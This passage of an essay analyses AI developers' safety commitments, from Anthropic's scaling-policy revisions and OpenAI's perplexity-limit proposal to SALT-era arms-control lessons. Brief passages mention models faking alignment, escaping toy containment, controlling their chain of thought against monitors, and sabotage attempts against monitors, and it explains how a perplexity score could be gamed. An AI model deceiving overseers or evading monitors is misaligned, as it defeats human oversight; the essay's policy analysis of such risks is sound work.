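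Karnofsky justifies acting early by arguing that using an escape clause at the last moment would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. This is reasonable, but an early change also spares the company from admitting that its models are dangerous, which the footnote would have required.

Habryka concludes more broadly that "if-then commitments are dead" and that campaigners should press for direct regulation. Karnofsky thinks that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match has changed how companies behave, while attempts to slow AI down have had little success. Both could be right. The release decisions of 2025 and 2026 fit Karnofsky's account of safeguards, but they give little reason to expect a company to keep a promise to stop when stopping is very expensive.

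### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI put its exception in the main text of the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

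The case for the clause is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an equally capable model is available without them, but still hinder legitimate users. The clause is also better drafted than Anthropic's old footnote in one respect, because it sets a minimum for the weakened safeguards.

That minimum could be very low, however, because it depends on the careless competitor's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse and the competitor's stop 50 percent. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 percent and remain more protective, but 400 of every 1,000 attempts on its model would then succeed instead of 10. The added harm depends on how many of those 400 would otherwise have succeeded with the competitor's model. Perhaps nearly all would if that model is free and just as good, but most might not if it is weaker or hard to get. The protection therefore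 comes mainly from the condition about overall risk, which depends on the undefined word "meaningfully" and on OpenAI's own assessment.

OpenAI's planned rewrite of its safety framework could improve the clause by requiring someone outside the company to confirm both the competitor's release and the estimate of added risk. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, can amend the framework without using the clause.

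### Retroactive if-then commitments

A developer that revises its conditions as it goes may end up accepting, one step at a time, a model it would once have refused to build. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on an online forum, proposes a remedy. Developers should act as if they had written if-then commitments a few years ago, and carry out whatever they would have promised then. The post imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause development if an AI did any of the following:

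- showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned
- broke out of containment in a toy example
- showed some degree of agentic capability, meaning an ability to pursue goals by taking actions

According to the post, models have now done all of these things or come close, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and developers have fully put them in place.

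Imagining what people in 2020 would have promised is useful because they had no product to protect. But nobody made this promise, and someone who writes it today knows which conditions models have met. The conditions may also be bad. For example, a program that can book a train ticket would have "some degree" of agentic capability. The post responds to possible doubts about whether models have really reached the milestones by arguing that a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause. That doesn't answer the objection that the milestones may be the wrong ones.

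Early thresholds can be wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed the level it first considered didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic was right, a strict retroactive rule would have forced it to put effort into the wrong danger.

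The exercise would be better if it used promises that companies really made. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The nearest threshold in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and it required, at a minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers. Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model past that line would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown in development and deployment. The two thresholds aren't identical, so Anthropic might not have crossed the old one. But Anthropic can still be asked whether it has the security it once considered necessary and, if not, what it has learned that makes less security acceptable. Its pause in general releases is some evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise, but the old promise also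 covered training.

### Telling a correction from a relaxation

A developer corrects a threshold when it learns that the threshold was in the wrong place and would have moved it even if no model had been close to reaching it. It relaxes a condition when its view of the danger hasn't changed but the promise has become too hard to keep. Relaxing a condition isn't always wrong, but outsiders should know whether a change is a correction, a relaxation or both. The same question arises when central banks replace their published thresholds.

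Timing is the obvious clue. Anthropic publishes a dated list of versions with its reasons, so readers can compare several changes with what came next.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | Capabilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels | First model released under ASL-3 about seven weeks later |
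| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | The few employees able to steal a model don't significantly affect the risk | The same release, eight days later |
| February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause | A careful developer can't reduce the risk alone | Told investors it had met the research threshold less than nine months later |
| May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons | The new wording better tracks the threat | Judged Mythos 5 to be below it two weeks later |

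These dates are weaker evidence of relaxation than they seem, because honest corrections also tend to come late. Developers often discover that a threshold is faulty when they first try to apply it. If nine in ten relaxations and six in ten corrections came shortly before a threshold began to matter, late timing would multiply the odds that a change was a relaxation by only 1.5.

If a threshold is in the wrong place, the developer can move it and keep the consequence of crossing it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic kept similar thresholds but removed the consequence, because it didn't expect competitors to adopt one. I would call that a relaxation, though Anthropic announced it openly and defended it with serious arguments. Anthropic also continued to publish what it thinks safety would require, so readers can see how far its own plans fall short.

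The May 2025 change is harder to classify. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the main danger was that large numbers of users would get round the safeguards. But Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated technical employees with access to the weights, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. This suggests the deadline mattered too. Anthropic didn't record in its change log whether its security would have met the earlier wording. Knowing this would help readers judge the change, because a company that already met the old standard had little to gain by weakening it.

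Whenever a developer changes its release conditions, it could help readers by publishing a verdict on current and forthcoming models under both the old and the new text. This would have helped with CB-2. The developer could add its forecast of when a model would have crossed the old threshold, and the objections of anyone it consulted, which at Anthropic would include the trust. It should also disclose serious doubts when they arise. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, which is good evidence that the change wasn't a sudden reaction to one model. But readers learned only a year later, on the day Anthropic dropped the promise, that he had thought it should be removed.

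Developers could also put a waiting period on any change that loosens a condition, while letting stricter rules take effect at once. With a wait of six months, the May 2025 change would not have applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the earlier standard, delay the release, or release the model and publicly admit that it had not met the standard.

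## The 2026 proposal for shared limits based on perplexity

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it blamed competitors who had made no such promise. A limit that bound every leading developer would remove most of that excuse. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to develop models beyond the limit, including models they did not release, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

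The proposal would apply to the internal models that ordinary release conditions don't cover. It is also an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense, but for a whole industry. Pachocki wants to base the condition partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He has said much less about what should happen once the condition is met.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a text of *N* tokens, and perplexity is its exponential:

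log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(next token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e<sup>log-perplexity</sup>

A model that always divides its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki's case for the measure rests on a simplified picture of how developers build a model. They first train it to predict a huge body of text. This step, called pretraining, produces a base model. They then use other methods, such as reinforcement learning, to bring out the base model's latent abilities. If new abilities come mainly from better prediction, the loss is the natural thing to track. It also stays useful for longer than a benchmark. Most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2, but its loss can still be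 compared with a modern model's on the same text.

Developers can also track the loss during pretraining, before anyone has given the model tools or built a product on it. They can often forecast the final loss from much smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they would have a fair idea whether a model would cross the limit before paying to train it. This is rarely possible with tests of hacking or laboratory skill.

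### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements along with the proposal, although they show competitors where the company stands.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
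| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A recent model | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Unknown |

The range of scores is narrow. On average, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model scoring 0.68 would be choosing between two. Small differences in the score therefore matter a great deal, as does any measurement error.

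These figures are based on a fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its internal codebase and kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki chose this code because OpenAI relies most on the numbers from it. He concedes that scores on code are a weak guide to the overall abilities of early models such as GPT-3.

OpenAI's scores have recently improved much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of the 13 models OpenAI listed. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach the window from 0.70 to 0.68 in five or six months, compared with about three or four years at the older rate. OpenAI attributes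 the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could set off a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

The flat scores before 2026 are a problem for his argument. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, almost entirely through reasoning and other training after the base model was finished. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted most of that progress.

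The flat stretch of the curve might also be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data.

Even if the curve is accurate, nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, as Pachocki acknowledges. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. That range is an extrapolation from a few earlier models. It comes with no explanation of how a model at 0.68 would cause harm that a model at 0.72 would not, which Koessler and colleagues would want before anyone fixed a capability threshold. The argument for stopping there is that the next abilities are unpredictable and might be dangerous.

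### Tokens and bytes

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers use different tokenisers, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040, but the first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second's into 1,700.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,040 | 1,040 |
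| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Crosses a line at 0.68? | No | Yes |
| Loss per byte, if the passage has 5,200 bytes | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the second model would have to stop, although the two predict equally well. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that this would happen to Anthropic, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A naive comparison would therefore put them significantly closer to any fixed limit. The second company could also exploit the rule by switching to a tokeniser that split the passage into fewer than 1,530 tokens, which would raise its score above 0.68 without making the model any worse.

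The same effect could distort OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokeniser splits the code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would hide a real improvement of that size.

Loss per byte removes this difference, since a byte is a fixed unit of stored text. Both models in the example score 0.20 per byte. A limit of 0.68 per token for the first model becomes 0.17 per byte, which the second model would reach at 0.52 per token. The rule needs careful wording to account for different tokenisers, but the correction is simple enough that they are not a reason to reject the rule.

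Measuring perplexity per byte still leaves open the choice of test text. A company that trains heavily on code will do better on code than one that concentrates on prose, even if their models are equally capable overall. OpenAI's test set may favour OpenAI, because its models could have learned the company's programming habits from other files. A developer could also train on material similar to the test set, which would improve its score without an equal gain in overall ability. Here, though, a better score brings the limit closer.

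HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supported Pachocki's effort and said that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset. That is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But according to PYMNTS, he also said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

A better test would use new text from several sources, written after the models' training data ends and chosen by someone outside the companies. Each new set would be harder or easier to predict than the last, so the tester would have to convert the limit to an equivalent one each time, as xAI could have done when it replaced MASK.

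### Getting round the number

Zach Stein-Perlman, who founded AI Lab Watch, replied to Manheim that developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities they care about. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

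A subtler version might be hard to notice. Suppose a developer has a model at 0.67 and trains it to be wrongly confident about one token in 500, adding 10 to the loss each time. This raises the average loss by 10/500, or 0.02, so the model now scores 0.69. An auditor who saw the loss on each token would have a good chance of spotting this, but one who saw only the average would have no chance. Manheim agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

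A developer could also respect the limit and keep improving its models by other means, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Mowshowitz thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture", and Stein-Perlman asks whether OpenAI means to allow unlimited training after pretraining.

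Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters. For 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated the perplexity of their base models in a way that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. He then fitted a linear model to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models as a group improved, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

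If this carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so an improvement that now takes a year would take up to about 23 months. The slowdown might well be smaller, because companies that couldn't pretrain better models would move money and staff to the methods that were still allowed. Partly for this reason, Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers, but he notes that halving the pace may still be worthwhile. He also got similar results with code, web text and other data, which is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's use of code.

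Two more of Pachocki's caveats affect where a limit should go. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so nobody can tell from the score how dangerous a model is. Nobody knows the floor either, which is the lowest loss that the inherent unpredictability of the text allows. On OpenAI's dataset, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove a third of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, but two-thirds if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so equal reductions in loss could become steadily more dangerous.

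### The undefined milestone

Even with a good measure of perplexity, developers would need to know when they could go past the limit. Pachocki gives one example of a milestone, "the development of a successor to CoT monitors". These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects them to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of being tested or trained. The example addresses a real weakness, since OpenAI had already found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could.

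*OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki had not specified what the proposal's milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. He also didn't name a first limit or a starting date. He expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and the line at 0.68 in the tokeniser example is only an illustration.

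"Development" could mean a paper that describes a promising method, a prototype that works on one company's models, or a system that every developer runs on all its agents. A company waiting to start an expensive training run would have a strong incentive to prefer the first reading.

Developers could replace the example with a test. They might require a monitor to catch 95 percent of sabotage attempts by a model that was trying to evade it, while raising a false alarm on no more than 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks. To show that catch rate with 95 percent confidence, the monitor would have to catch 59 attempts out of 59 (0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.05). But testers would have to plant most of those attempts or tell the model to make them, and a monitor that catches them may still miss sabotage that a model attempts without being told to. The monitor would also need to work on models beyond the limit,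 which nobody would have built yet.

The word "our" in the proposal is also ambiguous. Pachocki makes the limit depend on "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", which could mean the whole field's ability or each developer's. If it means the field's, one company's success would free all the others from the limit, including any that hadn't installed the new monitor. If each developer has to qualify separately, the first to build a good monitor could gain a lead by keeping it secret. A rule could avoid both results by requiring the company that qualifies first to share its method, and every other company to show that the method works on its own models.

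An outside verifier would need access to unreleased base models to check the loss, and to the monitoring system to check the milestone. Embedded evaluators might do both checks if companies gave them enough access, but OpenAI's current assessors have no power to stop a training run.

Stein-Perlman is more pessimistic. He thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a demanding milestone would turn the limit into an indefinite stop, and an easy one would lift the limit without making the next model safe. Developers would then face the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Agreeing on the milestone before anyone reaches the limit would reduce that pressure.

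### How other people and companies responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while, and said that discussing perplexity could advance the White House accord's aim of common safety standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR was "very glad" that OpenAI had published the data and hoped others would follow. She described perplexity as a natural measure to track and set limits on in many possible schemes for slowing development, without committing to a particular limit or milestone.

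Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly answered the tokeniser objection. According to Manheim, they said that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. Pachocki's wording supports them, since he wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Manheim still thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. The employees' reply also limits the credit OpenAI can claim so far. The company has published valuable data and asked for an agreement, but it hasn't committed to stopping at any score.

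The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in the post or in TechCrunch's report on it that any other developer had agreed to the idea. Eight days later, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. He would at first accept scores that can't be compared between companies, because the trend within one company's models is already informative.

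Anthropic seems to prefer a different measure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published by its chief executive, Amodei, on 30 November 2026, outlines a law to govern the pace of development. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified government agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has said it favours tests of capability without naming a concrete alternative to perplexity. Amodei's plan at least says what kind of body would decide, which Pachocki's doesn't, but neither plan specifies the safety requirement.

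Google's position is less clear. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. This is a fair technical point, but it doesn't commit Google to accepting or rejecting a shared limit.

### Compute caps and waiting periods

Stein-Perlman would rather limit the research than the models it produces. If developers may not train a model past a certain limit but can keep improving their methods, those improvements accumulate. The next model could then be a large jump once the limit is lifted, and a rival state that stole the methods could use them immediately. His first choice is a cap on the computing power ("compute") that companies may use for AI research and development. His second is a deployment lag, a compulsory delay before a developer can use a new model.

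A compute cap can be applied without judging what a model can do or whether a monitor is good enough, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can inspect a base model. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed amount of compute would achieve nine times as much after two years. Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason. A cap that covered experiments as well as large training runs would also slow the search for better algorithms, but probably wouldn't stop it.

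Amodei also rejects compute caps. He instead proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models but could still use it for safety work. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and it restricts use inside the company more than sale to the public.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers compute caps but has estimated what such delays would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

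| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, he estimates that a single six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. The figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain. They also assume that the waiting periods apply to every model improvement, whereas a perplexity limit might hold back pretraining for years. But they support Stein-Perlman's point that stopping a training run achieves little if research for the next one continues.

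Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment and postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either measure. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and the postponement lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment work. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety research during the 14 days.

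A waiting period also needs a definition of "significantly" more capable, and perplexity might be more useful for that than as a shared stopping point. For example, a new period could begin whenever a developer's best base model improved by 0.05 on a common test, which would happen about three times a year at OpenAI's 2026 pace. If that number were wrong, the result would be a few months' delay or one improvement released too early, and nobody would have to agree on a milestone to end the wait. The rule would need a second trigger for improvements made after pretraining, because otherwise a company could repeat the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 without starting a new waiting period.

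## How arms control treaties dealt with unclear limits

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), American and Soviet negotiators had to decide what "significantly" meant. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* summarises the two agreements the talks produced. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement capped each side's launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched missiles. Both agreements left important terms unclear, and the two governments argued about them for years.

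### Silos and "heavy" missiles

The SS-9 was the Soviet missile that most worried the United States. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as the largest and most powerful in the Soviet inventory in 1972. American negotiators wanted to limit launchers for heavy missiles, stop the Soviets from enlarging their silos, and define "heavy" so that light missiles couldn't gradually grow. They got the first two but not the definition.

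The American and Soviet delegations agreed that modernisation would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of missile silos. They defined the word in a separate exchange on the day of signing. The American ambassador, Gerard Smith, said it meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the Soviet minister, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) lists this as a common understanding, separate from the agreed statements that the heads of delegation initialled.

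The limit was unclear even with a number. A range is an odd choice for an upper limit, since an increase of 12 percent could be under or over it. Smith also didn't specify whether the silo's diameter and depth could each grow by 15 percent. A cylinder's volume is proportional to the square of its diameter, so increasing the diameter by 15 percent increases the volume by 32 percent (1.15<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.32). If the depth grows by 15 percent too, the volume rises by 52 percent (1.15<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.52).

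The negotiators fixed this in SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy, the treaty limited the increase in a silo's internal volume to 32 percent and let each country divide it between diameter and depth. It also defined the "original" volume as the volume on 26 May 1972 or on the day the silo became operational, whichever was later. Without that baseline, a country could have enlarged a silo in several steps and measured each increase from the previous one.

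Defining "heavy" caused much more trouble. The Soviets rejected every definition with a number in it, so the United States stated on its own that it would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed.

By early 1975 the Soviets were deploying the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume than their earlier light missile, the SS-11. Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memo with a Defense Department paper attached, describes the exchange that followed. The Americans said the SS-19 counted as significantly larger under their statement. The Soviets answered that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had settled the matter in 1972.

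The Defense Department accepted that the Soviets had violated neither the rule on heavy missiles nor the limit on silos. The arithmetic above suggests how they could build a missile that size and stay within the silo limit. On its loosest reading, the limit allowed 52 percent more volume, roughly the difference between the two missiles. The United States had therefore agreed to a limit that arguably allowed the kind of missile its own statement was meant to exclude.

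Officials had given some members of Congress the impression that the American statement controlled the problem. Sidney Graybeal, a former American representative on the body that handled these disputes, told a closed hearing in 1979 that members had asked him whether the SS-19, if not a technical violation, violated the agreement "as presented to Congress" (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). Graybeal thought that statements like the American one bound nobody, and he called the "spirit of the agreement" "an American invention". Critics of Anthropic had a similar experience when they relied on employees who described its policy as more binding than the text made it.

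The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account from the time, argues that the Soviets deliberately left terms undefined where a definition would have constrained weapons they were developing or about to test. The timing of the SS-19 fits this explanation. But the Soviets refused the definition openly, and the United States signed anyway. The parties to a joint text may leave a term undefined simply because one of them would reject the agreement if it were defined.

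SALT II finally defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed on the date the treaty was signed. (Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them.) The heaviest light missile was the disputed SS-19, so it set the upper limit for light missiles. The United States had lost the argument about the SS-19 but had ruled out anything larger. Because the negotiators tied this relative limit to a date, it can't drift upwards as a comparison with the current AI frontier does.

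The United States never ratified SALT II, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they would observe it, but the United States repudiated that commitment in 1986.

### Counting what a satellite can't see

Some of the limits in SALT II depended on what a missile could do. A missile that carries several independently targeted warheads can look much like one that carries a single warhead, so the negotiators agreed on presumptions. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also tested it with one. Similarly, if a country flew a cruise missile more than 600 kilometres, all missiles of that type counted as long-range.

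A developer could use this approach in a capability condition by treating every version of a model as having a dangerous capability if any version passed a test for it under any harness. GPT-6 Astra's high scores under one harness would then count despite its low scores under another. The rule would treat some harmless versions as dangerous, but it would end the argument over which result to believe.

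SALT II also let a country rebut some presumptions. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type didn't count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing it couldn't do a bomber's job. The Soviets promised to give 31 tanker aircraft such differences within six months. An equivalent for AI is much harder to think of. A developer can train a model to refuse requests or forget knowledge, but outsiders can't confirm from the weights that the ability is gone, and further training may bring it back.

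### Testing "in an ABM mode"

Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter" strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode". This was meant to stop either country from secretly turning its air defences into missile defences. In April 1972 the United States offered its own reading of the second phrase. Under this reading, a radar was being tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements of a cooperating target vehicle re-entering the atmosphere. Radars used for safety or instrumentation at a test range were exempt.

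During Soviet ballistic missile tests in 1973 and 1974, American intelligence picked up signals like those of the radar in the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system. The treaty allowed the Soviets to use the radar to record the tests, but not to start upgrading the SA-5. The two activities could look the same from a distance because they differed mainly in purpose.

The United States raised the matter in February 1975. The Soviets replied that they had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty allowed the use of other radars as instruments. By then the signals had stopped. In April the United States said it assumed both sides now agreed that such use would be inconsistent with the treaty, and was willing to close the case. Nobody had established what the radar was for. The State Department had a further reason not to worry, since upgrading the SA-5 would have required extensive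 changes to its other components, which American intelligence would have seen.

Graybeal thought the vague wording had helped. The Soviets could have designed a test just outside a numerical definition of an ABM mode, whereas general language let the United States object to whatever it saw. This is a good argument for standards over rules, but it depends on a rival who is watching and free to object. When a developer interprets its own policy, the developer gets the flexibility that vague wording provides.

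Vague wording did not always encourage restraint. In the 1980s the Reagan administration adopted a "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed more testing of space-based defences. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, calls this interpretation ill-conceived and notes that the United States later repudiated it.

By the 1990s the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles, and it became urgent to decide when these gained a forbidden capability. In September 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed two statements that set numerical limits. A system whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second was compliant, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on test targets applied to systems with faster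 interceptors, but the countries did not agree on whether those systems complied, so each would judge its own.

Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive at around 7 kilometres per second, so a defence tested within these limits would be unproven against them. The negotiators had mostly given up on deciding what a system could do, and instead limited the targets its owner could test it against. But President Clinton didn't submit the two statements to the Senate, and they never took effect. It had taken 25 years to agree on a limit for "capabilities", and the United States left the ABM Treaty less than five years later, in 2002.

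### A forum without a judge

The Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up in December 1972 under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, handled the SALT disputes. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met in Geneva at least twice a year to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission had no neutral member to break a tie, and neither side could impose its reading on the other.

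In the United States, intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, a group of officials from several departments judged whether it raised a question, and the president decided whether to take it to Geneva. Graybeal stressed that the agencies should only report and leave it to others to call something a violation. AI developers don't always separate these three jobs.

| Raised by | Concern | Reply | Outcome |
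|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1973 | New Soviet silos that might hold missiles | They were launch-control posts | The United States accepted this in 1977, after gathering more intelligence |
| United States, 1975 | Size of the SS-19 | The agreement limited launchers | The two sides moved the question to the SALT II talks |
| United States, 1975 | SA-5 radar | The radar was an instrument | The activity stopped |
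| Soviet Union, 1973 | Shelters over American missile silos | They kept out the weather | The United States shrank them by almost half, then stopped using them in 1979 |

The commission was at its best in handling a missed deadline. In early 1976 the Soviets had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines. Before the United States complained, the Soviets admitted that they hadn't finished 41 of them on time. They promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then. They kept both promises. The rule was clear, the Soviets admitted breaking it, and the United States could observe the consequence.

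Several things made this possible without a judge. Each country had satellites and other means of watching from outside, and both had promised not to interfere with them or use deliberate concealment. Each also had something to gain from the other's compliance. And the commission met in private, so the two sides could discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately declaring that the agreements had failed.

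Because the commission's discussions were private, the public couldn't tell whether it was settling disputes or burying them. The Defense Department paper said in 1976 that the controversy over Soviet compliance showed no sign of abating. Graybeal wanted to keep the discussions private but thought that publishing the results should be reconsidered. This approach seems sensible for disputes between AI developers and their reviewers, who also have secrets to protect.

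The commission was also slow. It took about four years to close the silo case, and the two sides signed a definition of a heavy missile more than four years after the Americans first complained about the SS-19. An AI developer might release a dozen models in that time.

### Measuring 150 kilotons

In July 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. No word in that limit needed a definition, but for years neither country could measure the other's explosions directly. American seismologists had to estimate the yield of a Soviet test from the waves that reached their instruments, using a formula of this kind:

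*m* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

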